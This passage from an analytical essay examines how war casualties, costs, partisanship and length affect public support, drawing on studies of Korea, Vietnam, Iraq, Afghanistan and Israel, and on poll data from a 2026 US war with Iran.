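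The amount of war news might also matter. *Priming Patriots*, a study of front-page war coverage and American opinion since 1950, found no consistent evidence that people update their views in response to the content of the news. It instead attributes changes in support to social identity, arguing that news of a conflict, good or bad, reminds people which side they belong to. If so, a war could lose support when it drops out of the headlines, even without new deaths or a change in politicians' positions.

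### Enemy body counts

In the spring of 2004, American officers in Iraq began telling reporters how many insurgents their troops had killed. The Pentagon had avoided such counts since Vietnam, where officials often exaggerated them. Boettcher and Cobb found that the push came from officers in the field, who complained that the public could not judge an operation by American deaths alone.

In an experiment in August 2005, 126 students at North Carolina State University read one of two versions of an invented newspaper report about a battle in Iraq. Both versions said that 25 Americans had died, but one added that 125 insurgents had died too. Among students who read only about the American deaths, 38% considered the battle a success, compared with 65% of those who also read about the insurgents. The difference came from being able to compare the American deaths with the insurgents' losses.

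In a larger experiment in February 2005, 383 students answered questions about the war as a whole, and the effects of the casualty reports depended on their politics. Reading only about American deaths made students who had not voted for Bush 19 percentage points more likely to call progress in Iraq very unsuccessful and 25 points more likely to favour withdrawal. Bush voters hardly reacted to the same report, but adding insurgent deaths made them 14 points more likely to call progress very successful. It made little difference whether the report gave five American deaths or 25.

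The first result is convincing, at least for students judging a single battle. The second experiment provides much weaker evidence. Boettcher and Cobb compared 16 effects, and only three passed even a lenient test of statistical significance, when chance alone would produce one or two. The pattern does fit Zaller's theory that people accept news that suits their side and discount the rest.

Students also gave the number of US deaths they thought had occurred in postwar Iraq and the number they would accept in a military intervention. Among Bush voters, 79% of those whose estimate was below their limit called the losses in Iraq acceptable, compared with 6% of those whose estimate was above it. Boettcher and Cobb took this as a sign that people do weigh casualties, but often use wrong figures. However, students who had already turned against the war may have guessed a higher toll or named a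 lower limit to fit that view.

Outside the laboratory, support for the Vietnam War collapsed even though news stories often reported enemy deaths. Of the *Times* stories that mentioned American deaths in Vietnam, 44% also mentioned enemy deaths, compared with 9% for Iraq and an average of 18% for the world wars and Korea. Boettcher and Cobb suspected that people would become numb to enemy body counts if nothing else improved, and the history of inflated counts gave Americans another reason to ignore them.

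### Separating the public's response from its leaders'

Mueller's curve would look the same whether people reacted directly to casualties or to politicians who had reacted to them. Suppose a tenfold rise in casualties lowers support by five points directly, and by another ten because it turns some politicians against the war. Polls will show a fall of 15 points. In a study that holds politicians' positions constant, only the five-point direct effect will appear, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that casualties hardly matter. If politicians stayed united behind the war, the same rise in casualties would lower support by only five points.

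Timing can help to distinguish the effect of losses from the effect of leaders' cues. If support falls after heavy losses while leaders of both parties still back the war, the public is responding to something other than its leaders. If support falls only after prominent politicians turn against the war, and mainly among their own followers, the cues probably matter more. But a politician who expects the public to turn against a war may speak out early, so a defection that comes before the fall in support does not prove that it caused the fall.

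Berinsky reports an experiment with 3,963 people about a hypothetical intervention in Korea, which independently varied the casualties, the purpose, and the positions of the two parties' leaders. His estimates imply the following effects on someone who would otherwise be about equally likely to support or oppose the intervention.

| | Leaders of both parties support it, instead of both opposing it | Low casualties instead of high |
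|---|---|---|
| Democrats | +25 points | +6 points |
| Republicans | +21 points | +4 points |
| Independents | +6 points | +9 points |

For people who identified with a party, the leaders' positions mattered several times as much as the casualties. The estimates for independents are too imprecise to show whether they responded to either. This is the most direct evidence for Berinsky's theory, but the war was imagined, which favours the theory because people had no experience of the fighting and knew of the losses only from a description. People can also reasonably treat agreement between rival politicians as evidence that a war is necessary or winnable. Those who follow a cue for that reason are still weighing costs and benefits, but they rely mostly on others' judgment.

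In real wars, some towns lose more soldiers than others, but national politicians speak to the whole country. If support drops further in towns with more deaths than in politically similar towns with fewer, the politicians' messages can't explain the difference.

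## Losses close to home, and losses that harden support

The national death toll is the same for everyone, but people in places that lose many soldiers hear more about the war from friends and local news. Several studies have compared opinion in these places with opinion elsewhere.

### Deaths in the same county or state

In an early comparison of this kind in 1997, Gartner, Segura and Michael Wilkening matched nine polls of about 6,500 Californians during the Vietnam War with each county's recent combat deaths, according to UC Davis' *Local casualties key to opinion of war, study finds*. People in counties with high recent death rates were less likely to support the war while losses were mounting, up to and including the Tet Offensive. Shortly afterwards, as losses began to slow, local deaths stopped predicting opinion, and personal characteristics such as race and income predicted it better.

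The main threat to this result is that counties differ in other ways besides their losses. A county that sends many young men to war may be poorer than its neighbours, or have other reasons to dislike the war. Local politicians may also turn against a war after deaths in their district, and voters could then still be following local cues rather than national ones.

*Deaths to local soldiers matter in shaping war opinion* (Grabmeier, 2009) describes a nationwide study of the Iraq war by Andrew Hayes and a colleague. People were more likely to favour withdrawal if at least one soldier from their home state had died in Iraq in the past two to three weeks, regardless of how many soldiers from elsewhere had died. A populous state like California has a recent death far more often than Wyoming, so the comparison is convincing only if it accounts for lasting differences between large and small states.

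Althaus, Bramlett and Gimpel (2012), in *When War Hits Home*, also found that deaths in Iraq of troops from people's own area affected support more than national deaths did, but that the effect faded quickly. People who followed the news closely reacted least. This fits poorly with the idea that citizens carefully track a war's costs, since the best-informed people should then react most. They may already have had firm views.

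An effect that fades within weeks can still matter if deaths continue. Suppose 70 soldiers die each month, roughly the American rate in Iraq in 2005 and 2006, and that states lose soldiers, on average, in proportion to their populations. About 50 soldiers then die every three weeks. A state with 2% of the population has a 63% chance of losing at least one of them, and a state with 10% is almost certain to. At any given time, most Americans would therefore live in a state that had lost a soldier in the previous three weeks. These deaths would keep support lower but would not reduce it further, because each new local death would only replace an older one that people had stopped reacting to.

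Political scientists Douglas Kriner and Francis Shen avoided the differences between places by running an experiment on the war in Afghanistan. Their 2012 report, summarised by The Journalist's Resource, covers 849 people recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read one of four versions of a news story about a soldier's death. The table shows the share who then said they opposed the war.

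| Style of story | Soldier from the reader's state | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| National: the battle and wider strategy | 62% | 53% (home state not given) |
| Local: the soldier's life and family | 62% | 50% (from another state) |

Sharing a home state with the soldier raised opposition by nine points in one style of story and 12 in the other. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 210 people, and chance could just about produce the smaller gap but is very unlikely to have produced both. The emotional details added nothing, which is surprising given how strongly people usually respond to an identified victim. But everyone in the experiment had to read about the soldier and gave their opinion straight afterwards. Outside an experiment, many people would miss the story and others would forget it.

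Evidence from other countries shows that news coverage matters too. Fetzer and colleagues' *Losing on the Home Front?* used surveys of 26,776 people in nine countries with troops in the international force in Afghanistan. Pollsters had not timed their interviews around battles, so people who answered after soldiers died should otherwise resemble those who answered before. Battlefield deaths increased both news coverage of the war and demand for withdrawal, but demand rose less when sport displaced the war in the news. This is good evidence that deaths can change opinion in the short term, but the comparison can't show what happens over years, because by then almost everyone has lived through the same deaths.

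### Knowing someone who died

In a 2008 article, Gartner studied personal ties to the dead using a 2006 Gallup survey about Iraq and a 2001 poll of Californians about the September 11 attacks, according to Newswise's *Ties to War Dead Are a Predictor of Likely Presidential Disapproval*. People who knew someone killed in the war or the attacks were less likely to approve of President Bush than people who didn't. According to UC Davis' *Ties to War Dead Predict Opinion of President*, the pattern held for Republicans and Democrats, and across races, ages and incomes.

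The Washington Times (2008) reported that almost a third of Americans knew someone killed in Iraq, and that 11% had a close personal tie to one of the dead. The second figure can't be literally true, because it amounts to about 25 million adults, or more than 8,000 for each of the roughly 3,000 Americans who had died by the end of 2006. Many respondents must have counted distant connections, or the question must have covered more than deaths.

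That makes it harder to know what caused what. If "knowing" a dead soldier is partly open to interpretation, people who already disliked the president may have been quicker to claim a connection. The pattern also appeared among Republicans, so party loyalty can't fully explain it, but Republicans differed in how much they liked Bush. Gartner also measured approval of the president, which is not the same as support for the war. According to CBS News, people with ties to the dead could disapprove of the president and still back military action.

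### Unequal sacrifice

Since the Second World War, American losses have fallen increasingly on poorer places. The University of Minnesota's *America's uneven war toll* describes how Kriner and Shen compared the quarter of communities that suffered the most casualties with the rest. In the Second World War, the two groups' median household incomes hardly differed. After adjusting for inflation, the median in the high-casualty communities was $5,000 lower in the Korean War, $8,200 lower in Vietnam and more than $11,000 lower in Iraq and Afghanistan. These figures describe communities, so they don't show that the soldiers came from poor families.

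Kriner and Shen found in a survey for *Invisible Inequality* that nearly half of Americans don't know this inequality exists, so few of its effects can come from people objecting to it. In two survey experiments in *Reassessing American Casualty Sensitivity*, Kriner and Shen (2014) told some participants about the inequality of losses in past wars. They accepted fewer casualties in future military missions than participants who weren't told. The effect was stronger for missions without a humanitarian purpose, and it was concentrated among people from states with high casualty rates in the Iraq War.

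The experiments show that fairness can affect how many deaths people accept, although participants were judging hypothetical missions. Learning that poorer communities lose more soldiers may also make people more suspicious of the government in general, which could lower their tolerance for deaths even without a specific concern about fairness. Where the inequality goes unnoticed, it may help sustain a war, because concentrating deaths in fewer communities leaves more communities without local losses.

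### The draft lottery

People can also turn against a war because they might have to fight in it. In December 1969 the US government held a lottery to decide the order in which it would draft young men to fight in Vietnam. Officials drew birth dates and gave each a number from 1 to 366. The army eventually called men with numbers up to 195, but none with higher numbers. Because the numbers were random, men with low and high numbers should have had similar opinions before the draw.

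Erikson and Stoker (2011), in *Caught in the Draft*, used a study that interviewed members of the high school class of 1965 before the draft lottery and again in 1973. Men with low numbers had become more opposed to the war, more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic than men with safe numbers. Their lottery numbers predicted their politics in 1973 better than the party they had identified with at school. Republicans with low numbers were especially likely to leave their party, according to Pacific Standard's *For Some Boomers, Political Affiliation A Matter of Chance*. The prospect of being drafted was apparently enough to cause the change, since military service did not account for it.

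Berinsky and Chatfield explain in *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Draft Lottery Numbers* that officials did not properly randomise the 1969 draft numbers, and men born late in the year fared differently from the rest. This seems to have had little effect on studies of opinion. The small sample is a bigger concern. Green and Hyman-Metzger (2024) put it at 260 in the supplementary material to *The Vietnam Draft Lottery and Whites' Racial Attitudes*, and note that the effect appeared only among men bound for college. Other lottery studies they list had mixed results. At three Illinois universities, students at risk in the 1971 lottery were more likely to want a rapid withdrawal. But at Northwestern University, draft risk did not affect whether students signed an anti-war petition, and another study suggested that high risk may have made men more conservative.

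Washington Monthly reports that men with low draft lottery numbers still had a worse opinion of the Vietnam War than other men in 1982 and 1997, but by then they were no longer much more liberal. Between 2014 and 2016, Green, Davenport and Hanson surveyed men from the lottery years for *Are There Long-Term Effects of the Vietnam Draft on Political Attitudes* (2018) and found no appreciable effect of draft risk on a wide range of political attitudes.

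A son's draft risk affected his parents too, and local deaths made the effect stronger. Tiffany Davenport, writing for LSE (2014), compared registered voters whose sons drew risky or safe numbers in the draft lotteries of 1969 to 1971. Parents of sons at high risk were more than four percentage points more likely to vote in the 1972 presidential election, and seven to nine points more likely in towns that had already lost someone in the war. The result shows that a distant war became more urgent to people when it threatened their family, especially if someone from their town had already died, but it doesn't show whether they opposed the war. The president's authority to draft men expired in June 1973, so American families did not face this risk during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

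### When deaths become a reason to continue

Deaths can also make people more determined to fight on. *Sunk-cost reasoning* means treating losses already suffered as a reason to continue, so that the dead will not have died in vain. Anger at the enemy can increase support for the war even among people who don't reason this way. Supporters may also stay loyal to a government or cause because they have already put so much into it. Any of the three could produce steady or rising support in polls after heavy losses, but they depend on different conditions.

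The simple rule p × V > C, which weighs the chance and value of success against the deaths still to come, ignores past deaths. Someone who wants to redeem them adds a further benefit, S, which only success can deliver:

p × (V + S) > C

Suppose someone values the aim at 2,000 deaths, sees a 50% chance of success and expects 1,500 more deaths. Without S, the value they place on redeeming the soldiers who have already died, their limit is 1,000 more deaths and they want to stop. If S is 1,200 deaths, the limit rises to 1,600 and they want to continue. If the chance of success then falls to 10%, the limit drops to 320 and they want to stop again. In this model, sunk-cost reasoning can prolong support for a war with heavy losses, but only while people think it can still be won. The model also implies that more deaths harden support only if they raise S enough to outweigh their effect on people's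 forecasts of success and future losses.

Getmansky and Weiss (2019), in *War and Politics*, cite a small number of works suggesting that deaths can raise support for a war, because some voters see them as an investment to be redeemed by continuing to fight. These works include two studies of how people respond to casualties. "Don't Let Them Die in Vain" (Boettcher and Cobb, 2009) examines how different ways of describing casualties affect tolerance for an escalating commitment in Iraq, and Schott, Scherer and Lambert (2011) study war casualties as sunk costs. The claim applies to some voters under some conditions, so support among the public as a whole can still fall.

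Deaths alone don't seem to trigger this reasoning reliably, since reports of American deaths barely changed the views of Bush voters in Boettcher and Cobb's earlier experiment with students. Supporters may need someone to tell them that leaving would waste the sacrifice. If so, whether support hardens depends partly on leaders. Opponents can use the same deaths to argue against sending more soldiers to die.

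### Koch's investment model

In *Casualties and Incumbents*, Michael Koch (2011) applies a model of couples' relationships to voters. The psychologist Caryl Rusbult's investment model holds that people stay in a relationship because they are satisfied with it, lack a better alternative, or would lose much of what they have put into it by leaving. Casualties increase what voters have invested in a government's policy, which can make them more likely to vote for the party in power. Unlike sunk-cost reasoning on its own, the model gives the opposition an important role, because a voter with an attractive alternative may abandon the governing party despite the investment.

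Koch tested the model with election results from 23 countries and survey answers from individual British voters. Both supported the model, with higher casualties going with more votes for the governing party. In Britain, the shift towards the government appeared among people with a weak attachment to the Liberal Democrats and among supporters of smaller parties such as the Greens. This is odd if investment is the cause, since the government's own supporters had presumably invested more in its wars.

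Voters may also back a government while disliking its war, because they trust the opposition even less or think that changing leaders while soldiers are fighting would be risky. Governments also choose which wars to fight and try to limit their losses. As Getmansky and Weiss point out, heavy casualties are therefore more likely where leaders expect them to do little political harm. This could make casualties appear to help governments even if the losses win over no voters.

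The two main American cases fit the model poorly. The president's party lost the White House in 1952, during the Korean War, and in 1968, during Vietnam. Koch treats these elections as exceptions and notes that the sitting president did not run in either. That may have weakened voters' attachment to the government, but presidents who are losing support over a war have good reason not to run, so the war may also explain why they didn't.

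### Anger, blame and Israel's 1973 war

Where the enemy is close to home, deaths can turn people against their leaders without making them more willing to make concessions for peace. Research by Arzu Kibris, cited by Getmansky and Weiss, found that local police deaths in Turkey were associated with more votes for nationalist parties, which voters considered more competent on security. Anger at the attackers would explain this, as would a belief that the government had failed to protect people.

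Getmansky and Weiss studied the war that began on 6 October 1973, when Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel. More than 2,200 Israeli soldiers died in about three weeks, close to 0.1% of the population. Because voters had not expected the war and their government had not chosen to start it, the case largely avoids the selection problem in Koch's data. The attack also interrupted an election survey, with 2,487 interviews before it and 1,172 afterwards. Support for Prime Minister Golda Meir and Defence Minister Moshe Dayan was lower after the war. People were also less likely to say they would vote for the governing Labor party and more likely to choose Likud, its hawkish rival.

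That comparison reflects the whole shock of the war, including the failure to foresee it. To isolate the effect of the deaths, Getmansky and Weiss compared voting in places that had lost soldiers with voting in places that had not. The table shows the difference in percentage points and how it changed in the 1973 and 1977 elections.

| | All localities | Urban localities only |
|---|---|---|
| Labor's lead in places with deaths, before the war | 15.6 | 27.5 |
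| Change after the war | −2.5 | −9.4 |
| Likud's lead in places with deaths, before the war | 2.4 | 17.6 |
| Change after the war | −0.6 (not distinguishable from zero) | +8.0 |

Here "lead" means how much better the party did in places with deaths than in places without them. Urban towns with deaths were very different from those without them to begin with, so the apparent large swing from Labor to Likud may not be an effect of the deaths. Some of the towns without deaths were probably Arab, since most Arab citizens of Israel did not serve in the army. The estimates are valid only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the deaths, which is doubtful when Labor had far more support to lose in one group than in the other. The gain for Likud also disappeared when Getmansky and Weiss counted only places with especially heavy losses as affected.

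Their survey doesn't measure anger directly either. After the war, more people named security as Israel's main problem, but more also named peace. Some voters may have moved to Likud because they wanted a tougher policy towards Egypt and Syria, and others because they blamed Labor for being caught unprepared.

Looking at the two elections separately gives a rare indication of how long hardened support might last. Across all localities, deaths may have raised Labor's vote in December 1973, about two months after the fighting with Egypt ended, but they lowered it over the longer term. If the early gain was real, bereaved communities first stood by the government and later turned against it. Their early support could have come from a rally effect or from reluctance to admit that the deaths had been avoidable, but either way it had gone by the 1977 election.

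## Time, money and other costs that wear a public down

Wars also take money, time and comfort from people, and these losses reach far more households than deaths do. It is hard to tell whether they erode resolve on their own, because they usually mount as deaths do. The US war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, separates material losses from deaths better than most wars do. It disrupted the oil trade almost at once, but only 23 American service members had died in it by late October.

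The rule that people fight on while p × V > C can cover these burdens if C includes more than deaths. Suppose a war costs a household $100 a month in higher prices. A household that expects two more months of war faces another $200, while one that expects another year faces $1,200. Support can therefore fall when people come to expect a longer war, even if the monthly cost stays the same. War weariness may also make each month harder to bear than the last. If people adapt instead, the same $100 bothers them less over time.

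### Taxes, loans and repeated call-ups

A government can make a war feel cheaper by borrowing. The political scientists Gustavo Flores-Macías and Sarah Kreps tested this in survey experiments in the United States and Britain, published as *Borrowing Support for War*. People supported a war less when they read that taxes, rather than borrowing, would pay for it. This is good evidence that a visible financial cost can reduce support independently of deaths. But the experiments measured reactions to reading about a tax, and people might react differently after paying one for several years.

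In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate that the war with Iran had cost $37.5 billion, up from an estimate of $29 billion in May, according to Xinhua's *Only 1 in 3 Americans supports war against Iran* (2026). That is about $110 per person in the country. Few people would notice such a sum in the federal budget, but expensive fuel resembles a war tax because drivers notice the price of petrol every time they fill up.

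Military service also takes people's time. Israel called up roughly 300,000 reservists after Hamas attacked it on 7 October 2023, and at first more people reported than the army had asked for. Many have since served several tours, leaving jobs and young children each time. By spring 2025, Israeli news organisations were reporting that turnout had dropped sharply, although their estimates varied widely.

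Repeated call-ups probably contributed to the drop in turnout, but some reservists had also come to doubt the war's aims, and many resented that most ultra-Orthodox men did not serve. Turnout also measures willingness to bear personal hardship, which differs from support for the war, since a reservist who can't face a fourth tour may still want the army to fight on.

### The course of the war with Iran

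The war began with US and Israeli air strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf. President Donald Trump agreed to a ceasefire on 7 April but imposed a naval blockade six days later, and Iran broke its promise to reopen the strait. An interim agreement signed on 17 June soon broke down, and both sides stepped up their strikes in July. Trump paused US strikes on 27 July. On 9 November he said the war "militarily is effectively over" (Madhani, 2026, *War with Iran ‘effectively over’*).

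By late October, the Pentagon had counted 23 US military deaths and 865 wounded in the Iran war (Frank, 2026, *Iran war US military death toll rises to 23*). Enemy fire killed 11, and the other 12 deaths were non-hostile, including six in the crash of a refuelling aircraft in March. About 38 Americans were wounded for each one who died, compared with fewer than three in Korea, so counting casualties rather than deaths makes the war look much bloodier.

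In *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag*, a University of Maryland review, Ramsay and Gallagher (2026) compared American polls from the first two months of the war. The table combines some of their figures with later polls.

| Date of poll (2026) | Stage of the war | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February – 4 March | First strikes | 27% to 50% backed the military action |
| 27–29 March | Bombing under way | 35% approved of the strikes (Reuters/Ipsos) |
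| 17–20 April | Ceasefire and blockade | 31% supported the war (YouGov) |
| 24–26 July | Renewed strikes | One in three supported the war (Reuters/Ipsos) |
| 28 September – 4 October | Seven months in | 33% approved of Trump's handling of it (Pew) |
| 10–12 November | After Trump's "effectively over" | 68% of likely voters approved of ending military action (Rasmussen) |

The questions differ too much for the table to show a precise trend. Most pollsters asked about "military action" or "strikes", and Ramsay and Gallagher found that questions using the word "war", as YouGov's did, drew the least support. Repeated questions are a better guide, and they show support falling by between five and ten points between March and July. Quinnipiac University found that support among registered voters fell from 40% in early March to 30% in a poll released in late July. Reuters/Ipsos recorded 38% in mid-March,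 35% at the end of the month and about 33% in late July.

Opinion changed little after that. Opposition reached 54% in late summer, the highest level Navigator Research had recorded (*Six Months into the War with Iran, Opposition Hits a New High*, 2026). Pew's autumn poll found that 65% disapproved of Trump's handling of the war (Hartig, *Iran Conflict Remains Deeply Unpopular*, 2026), the same share as in a May *New York Times*/Siena poll listed in the Jewish Virtual Library's compilation.

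### Who rallied

Support for the war never rallied to a majority. Fox News found voters split 50–50 in the first days, CNN found 41% in favour and Marist 44%. The first Reuters/Ipsos poll found much lower support, with 27% approving and 43% disapproving, but 29% were not sure, according to New India Abroad (2026). Among people with an opinion, 39% approved, close to CNN's result. Trump's job approval did not rise either, averaging 41% just before the war and 39% by the April ceasefire.

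Support did rise from its pre-war level, however. A University of Maryland poll in early February found that only 21% of the public and 40% of Republicans favoured attacking Iran, while nearly a third of the public had no view. An early poll taken after the strikes began found 77% of Republicans in support, according to Brookings' *Most Americans say the Iran war is bad for America* (2026). The polls asked different questions, and endorsing a war that has started is easier than calling for one. But a 37-point rise is too large to dismiss, so it seems that Republicans rallied and almost nobody else did.

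People outside the president's party moved the other way. In late February, 62% of Democrats and 38% of independents opposed military action, according to YouGov (2026). In its 17–20 April poll, 89% of Democrats and 66% of independents opposed the war. Many independents had been undecided, and most of them turned against the war in its first weeks.

### Deep opposition with few deaths

Casualties cannot explain why support was so low at the start. Business Recorder reported that the first Reuters/Ipsos poll closed before the US military announced any American casualties. By 22 March, when at most 15 service members had died, 59% of Americans told Pew that using force had been the wrong decision. A majority first called the Iraq war a mistake after 15 months and around 800 deaths.

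The contrast with Vietnam is even greater. Small Wars Journal's *American Public Sours to Iran War [Much] Faster Than Vietnam* (2026) cites a July YouGov poll in which disapproval of the decision to attack Iran exceeded approval by 30 points. Opinion on Vietnam took six years to become that negative. The two polls used different questions, but wording could not plausibly explain why opinion was as negative after about 20 deaths as it was after tens of thousands.

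With a at 120 and b at 15, Mueller's curve would put support at about 76% after the 888 casualties counted by late October. To match the actual level of about a third, a would have to be around 77. Lowering a makes the equation fit, but it is only another way of saying that the war was unpopular for reasons other than casualties.

Support also had little room to fall because it started low. Most of the reluctant supporters who usually turn against a war early never backed this one. A third of Americans still supported it in July, about the same share that Feaver and Gelpi called solid hawks.

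However, many of these supporters may be loyal to Trump rather than to military force. In July, 77% of Republicans who identified with his Make America Great Again movement thought the war had been worth its costs, compared with 41% of other Republicans, according to *7 in 10 Americans Say Iran War Not Worth Fighting* (Smeltz and El Baz, 2026). Loyalists might immediately stop supporting the war if Trump did, while people who support it because they favor military force would not.

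### Partisanship and the case for war

Party loyalty shaped opinion on the war. Smeltz and El Baz found that 63% of Republicans thought it worth the costs, while 91% of Democrats and 76% of independents did not. A Republican president in a polarised country might therefore seem unable to win majority support for any war.

Public opinion of the US air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 is evidence against that view. FDD's *New Survey Reveals 60 Percent of Americans Approved of U.S. Strikes* (2025) reports that five months later, approval stood at 60% overall, 83% among Republicans and 39% among Democrats. The president, the enemy and the party divide were the same as in 2026. Yet AP-NORC's *Most say the war with Iran is not worth fighting* (2026) reports that by July 2026 only 10% of Democrats thought the new war had been worthwhile. Partisanship may have limited Democratic support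 for military action, but it can't explain why support was so much lower for the new war than for the 2025 strikes.

The two results are not strictly comparable. The Reagan Institute (2025) asked about the 2025 operation long after it was over, and described it as a "targeted airstrike" on nuclear facilities. Approval at that point fits Eichenberg's finding that the public judges an intervention by its outcome. But when Fox News asked about the same strikes in the first days of the 2026 war, only 30% called them mostly a success. Americans may have approved of the 2025 strikes mainly because they were short and cheap, or the new war may have persuaded some of them that the earlier strikes had failed.

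Trump also made little effort to win the public over before the war. Hurley (2026), in *Does U.S. public opinion support President Trump on the war in Iran?*, contrasts this with the months George H. W. Bush spent building a coalition before the Gulf War and the six-month campaign before the invasion of Iraq. In CNN's first poll, only 27% of Americans thought the United States had tried hard enough at diplomacy. A week later, 59% told Quinnipiac that Iran had not posed an imminent military threat.

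Making the case for war earlier would probably have helped most with independents, because so many of them were undecided in February. It might have helped less with Republicans, who came to support the war without it. The jump in Republican support suggests that a president's party may now support a war without much of an argument, although Hurley argues that not even persuadable Republicans shifted when the war began. Any campaign for public support before the war would also have given critics more time to make their case.

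### Unclear aims and doubts about success

The administration began with five objectives: destroying Iran's missile programme, destroying its navy, neutralising the armed groups it backs, keeping it from getting a nuclear weapon, and encouraging Iranians to overthrow their government. Hurley argues that these goals implied different ideas of victory, so that even sympathetic Americans could not tell what they were supposed to support.

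In early March, 62% of respondents told Quinnipiac that the administration had not clearly explained its reasons for the war, and in late July 69% told Reuters/Ipsos that Trump had not explained its goals. These answers may partly reflect opposition to the war, since people who dislike a war readily complain about how leaders explain it. But four in ten Republicans said the same in July, when most Republicans still thought the war was worth fighting, so at least some of the confusion was genuine.

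There is weaker evidence that the aim of regime change in particular put people off. Jentleson's ranking suggests that it should have, because Americans usually like that kind of mission least. Yet CNN's first poll found 44% in favour of trying to overthrow the Iranian government, slightly more than the 41% who approved of the military action. Americans objected far more to sending troops to overthrow the government, which 65% opposed in July.

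Doubts about success appeared early and grew. Brookings notes that in April Pew found 51% thought the military action was going badly, up six points from March. In May, fewer than one in six Americans, and only 39% of Republicans, thought the United States was winning or had won. This fits Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler's argument about expected success. It is also consistent with Berinsky's objection, since only 1% of Democrats thought the United States was winning, and partisanship must have influenced some of those answers.

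However, people could support the war without believing that the United States was winning. In July, 31% said that the war had been worth its costs, about twice the share who had thought in May that the United States was winning. Some of these supporters may have expected an eventual victory, and others may have thought that the damage to Iran had value even without one.

### Fuel prices

News reports often blamed the unpopularity of the Iran war on fuel prices. Oil prices rose more than 40% within the first two weeks, according to Change Research's *Voters Question U.S. Military Action in Iran* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Gas Prices Are Americans’ Top Concern in Iran War* (2026) reports that by late March, 69% of Americans were concerned about higher fuel prices, more than were concerned about heavy military casualties or terrorist attacks in the United States.

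Worry about prices also divided Republicans. Among Republicans very concerned about prices, 56% trusted Trump to make good decisions on Iran, compared with 86% of those who were not concerned. Party loyalty alone can't explain this 30-point gap, since both groups are Republicans. But Republicans who already had doubts about Trump may have been less willing to believe that the price rise would be brief, in which case distrust would have caused the worry.

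Rising fuel prices cannot explain why support started low. In the CNN poll that ended on 1 March, the second day of the war, 60% disapproved of the military action, before most drivers could have paid more for fuel. Ramsay and Gallagher add that majorities had objections unrelated to prices. For example, 62% wanted Trump to get approval from Congress before taking further action.

Fuel prices could still explain part of the later decline. The share of Americans who said that rising petrol prices had hurt their household finances grew from 55% in mid-March to 63% in May, The Jerusalem Post reported. But the share who thought the war was worth it barely changed in Reuters/Ipsos polls, from 24% in mid-April to 23% in mid-May. Fuel prices may have done most of their damage to support before mid-April, or the people they hurt may already have opposed the war.

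The fighting in July makes the causes even harder to separate. Between 7 July and late October, eight more Americans died and 448 were wounded, more than in the first four months. Support in the Quinnipiac series reached its lowest point in July. New losses may have caused the drop, but the June agreement also collapsed that month and shipping was disrupted further. Each of these gave people a reason to expect a longer war.

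### How length affects resolve

Most Americans expected a long war from the start, and that majority grew. The share who told Reuters/Ipsos that US involvement would go on for an extended period rose from 60% to 65% in March and reached 80% by July. On the simple household calculation, a longer forecast raises the expected cost of the war even if fuel prices rise no further and nobody else dies.

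Two polls suggest that people object to the length of a war in itself. At the end of March, 66% of Americans wanted to end US involvement in Iran quickly, even without achieving all its goals, according to Daily Sabah's *Most Americans want quick Iran exit despite war outcome* (2026). Only 27% preferred to pursue all the goals if this meant an extended conflict, fewer than the 35% who approved of the strikes in the same poll. A month later, a poll by ABC and the *Washington Post* found that 46% were willing to push Iran for a better deal "even if it means resuming US military ...", although only 36% thought that using force had been right.

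The April question did not mention a long war, which may be why more people were ready to carry on. But a ceasefire had also replaced the bombing by then, and the question gave the alternative as "a worse deal" rather than unmet goals. An experiment that changed only the expected length of the war would show whether length made the difference.

Republicans show the same reluctance. At the end of March, 40% of them chose a quick exit, although only 20% opposed the war in late April. In Iraq, by contrast, more people wanted the troops to stay than thought the war had been worth it. Supporters of the war with Iran seem to have backed a short campaign, and some would have ended it before it became a long one.

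Most Americans wanted the war to end quickly but rejected some of Iran's terms. In April, 70% wanted a deal as quickly as possible, but only 35% would accept one that let Iran keep its enriched uranium. By July, 74% called that concession unacceptable and 68% rejected Iranian control of the strait, while 70% would let Iran sell its oil abroad. American resolve therefore varied by issue, much as Ukrainian resolve differed between territory and independence.

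Polls taken just after the midterm elections in November show the same tension. Rasmussen Reports' *Most Don't Think Iran War Made World Safer* found that 68% of likely voters approved of ending military action and 24% were against it. Yet the Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026) found that a majority favoured expanding limited military operations, and that approval of the action against Iran had fallen in recent months. If the two samples represent similar populations, some people must have held both views. They may want to end the war as it has been fought but keep the option of occasional strikes, which they expect to be brief.

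### Whether people get used to a burden

Support for the war changed little after April compared with the gap between the parties. This is more likely because few persuadable supporters remained than because Americans had got used to the war's costs. More households said in May than in March that fuel prices had hurt them, and at the end of July, after five months of high prices, most Americans told AP-NORC that the cost of petrol was causing them stress.

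Ukraine provides better evidence of endurance. The share of Ukrainians ready to bear the war as long as necessary held steady for nearly two years, through blackouts, displacement and heavy losses, before it fell. People can evidently bear severe burdens for a long time when they think their country's survival depends on doing so. But the polls measured willingness to endure, not suffering, so they can't show whether the hardship became less painful or people bore it despite the pain.

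To find out whether a burden reduces support for the war, researchers would have to interview the same people repeatedly, asking how much the burden troubles them and whether they still support the war. A lasting fall in American fuel prices would also provide a test. If support then recovered among people who had struggled to pay for petrol, but not among others, high fuel prices would have been lowering it.

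## From lost support to withdrawal, and the strategy of outlasting an opponent

Democratic governments often fight on for years after most of the public has turned against a war, so an opponent who hopes to outlast that public must also survive until the government withdraws. At the end of March 2026, two-thirds of Americans wanted a quick end to the war with Iran. In November, President Trump was still weighing whether to resume large-scale bombing.

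### How long governments fight on

| War | First majority against it | End of the fighting or withdrawal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | February–March 1952 | Armistice, July 1953 | about 1 year 5 months |
| Vietnam | August 1968 | Ceasefire, January 1973 | about 4 years 5 months |
| Iraq | June 2004 | Last troops leave, December 2011 | about 7 years 6 months |
| Iran | March 2026 | None by late November 2026 | over 8 months |

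For Korea, Vietnam and Iraq, the majority refers to respondents who told Gallup that the war was a mistake. For Iran, it refers to respondents who told Pew that using force was the wrong decision.

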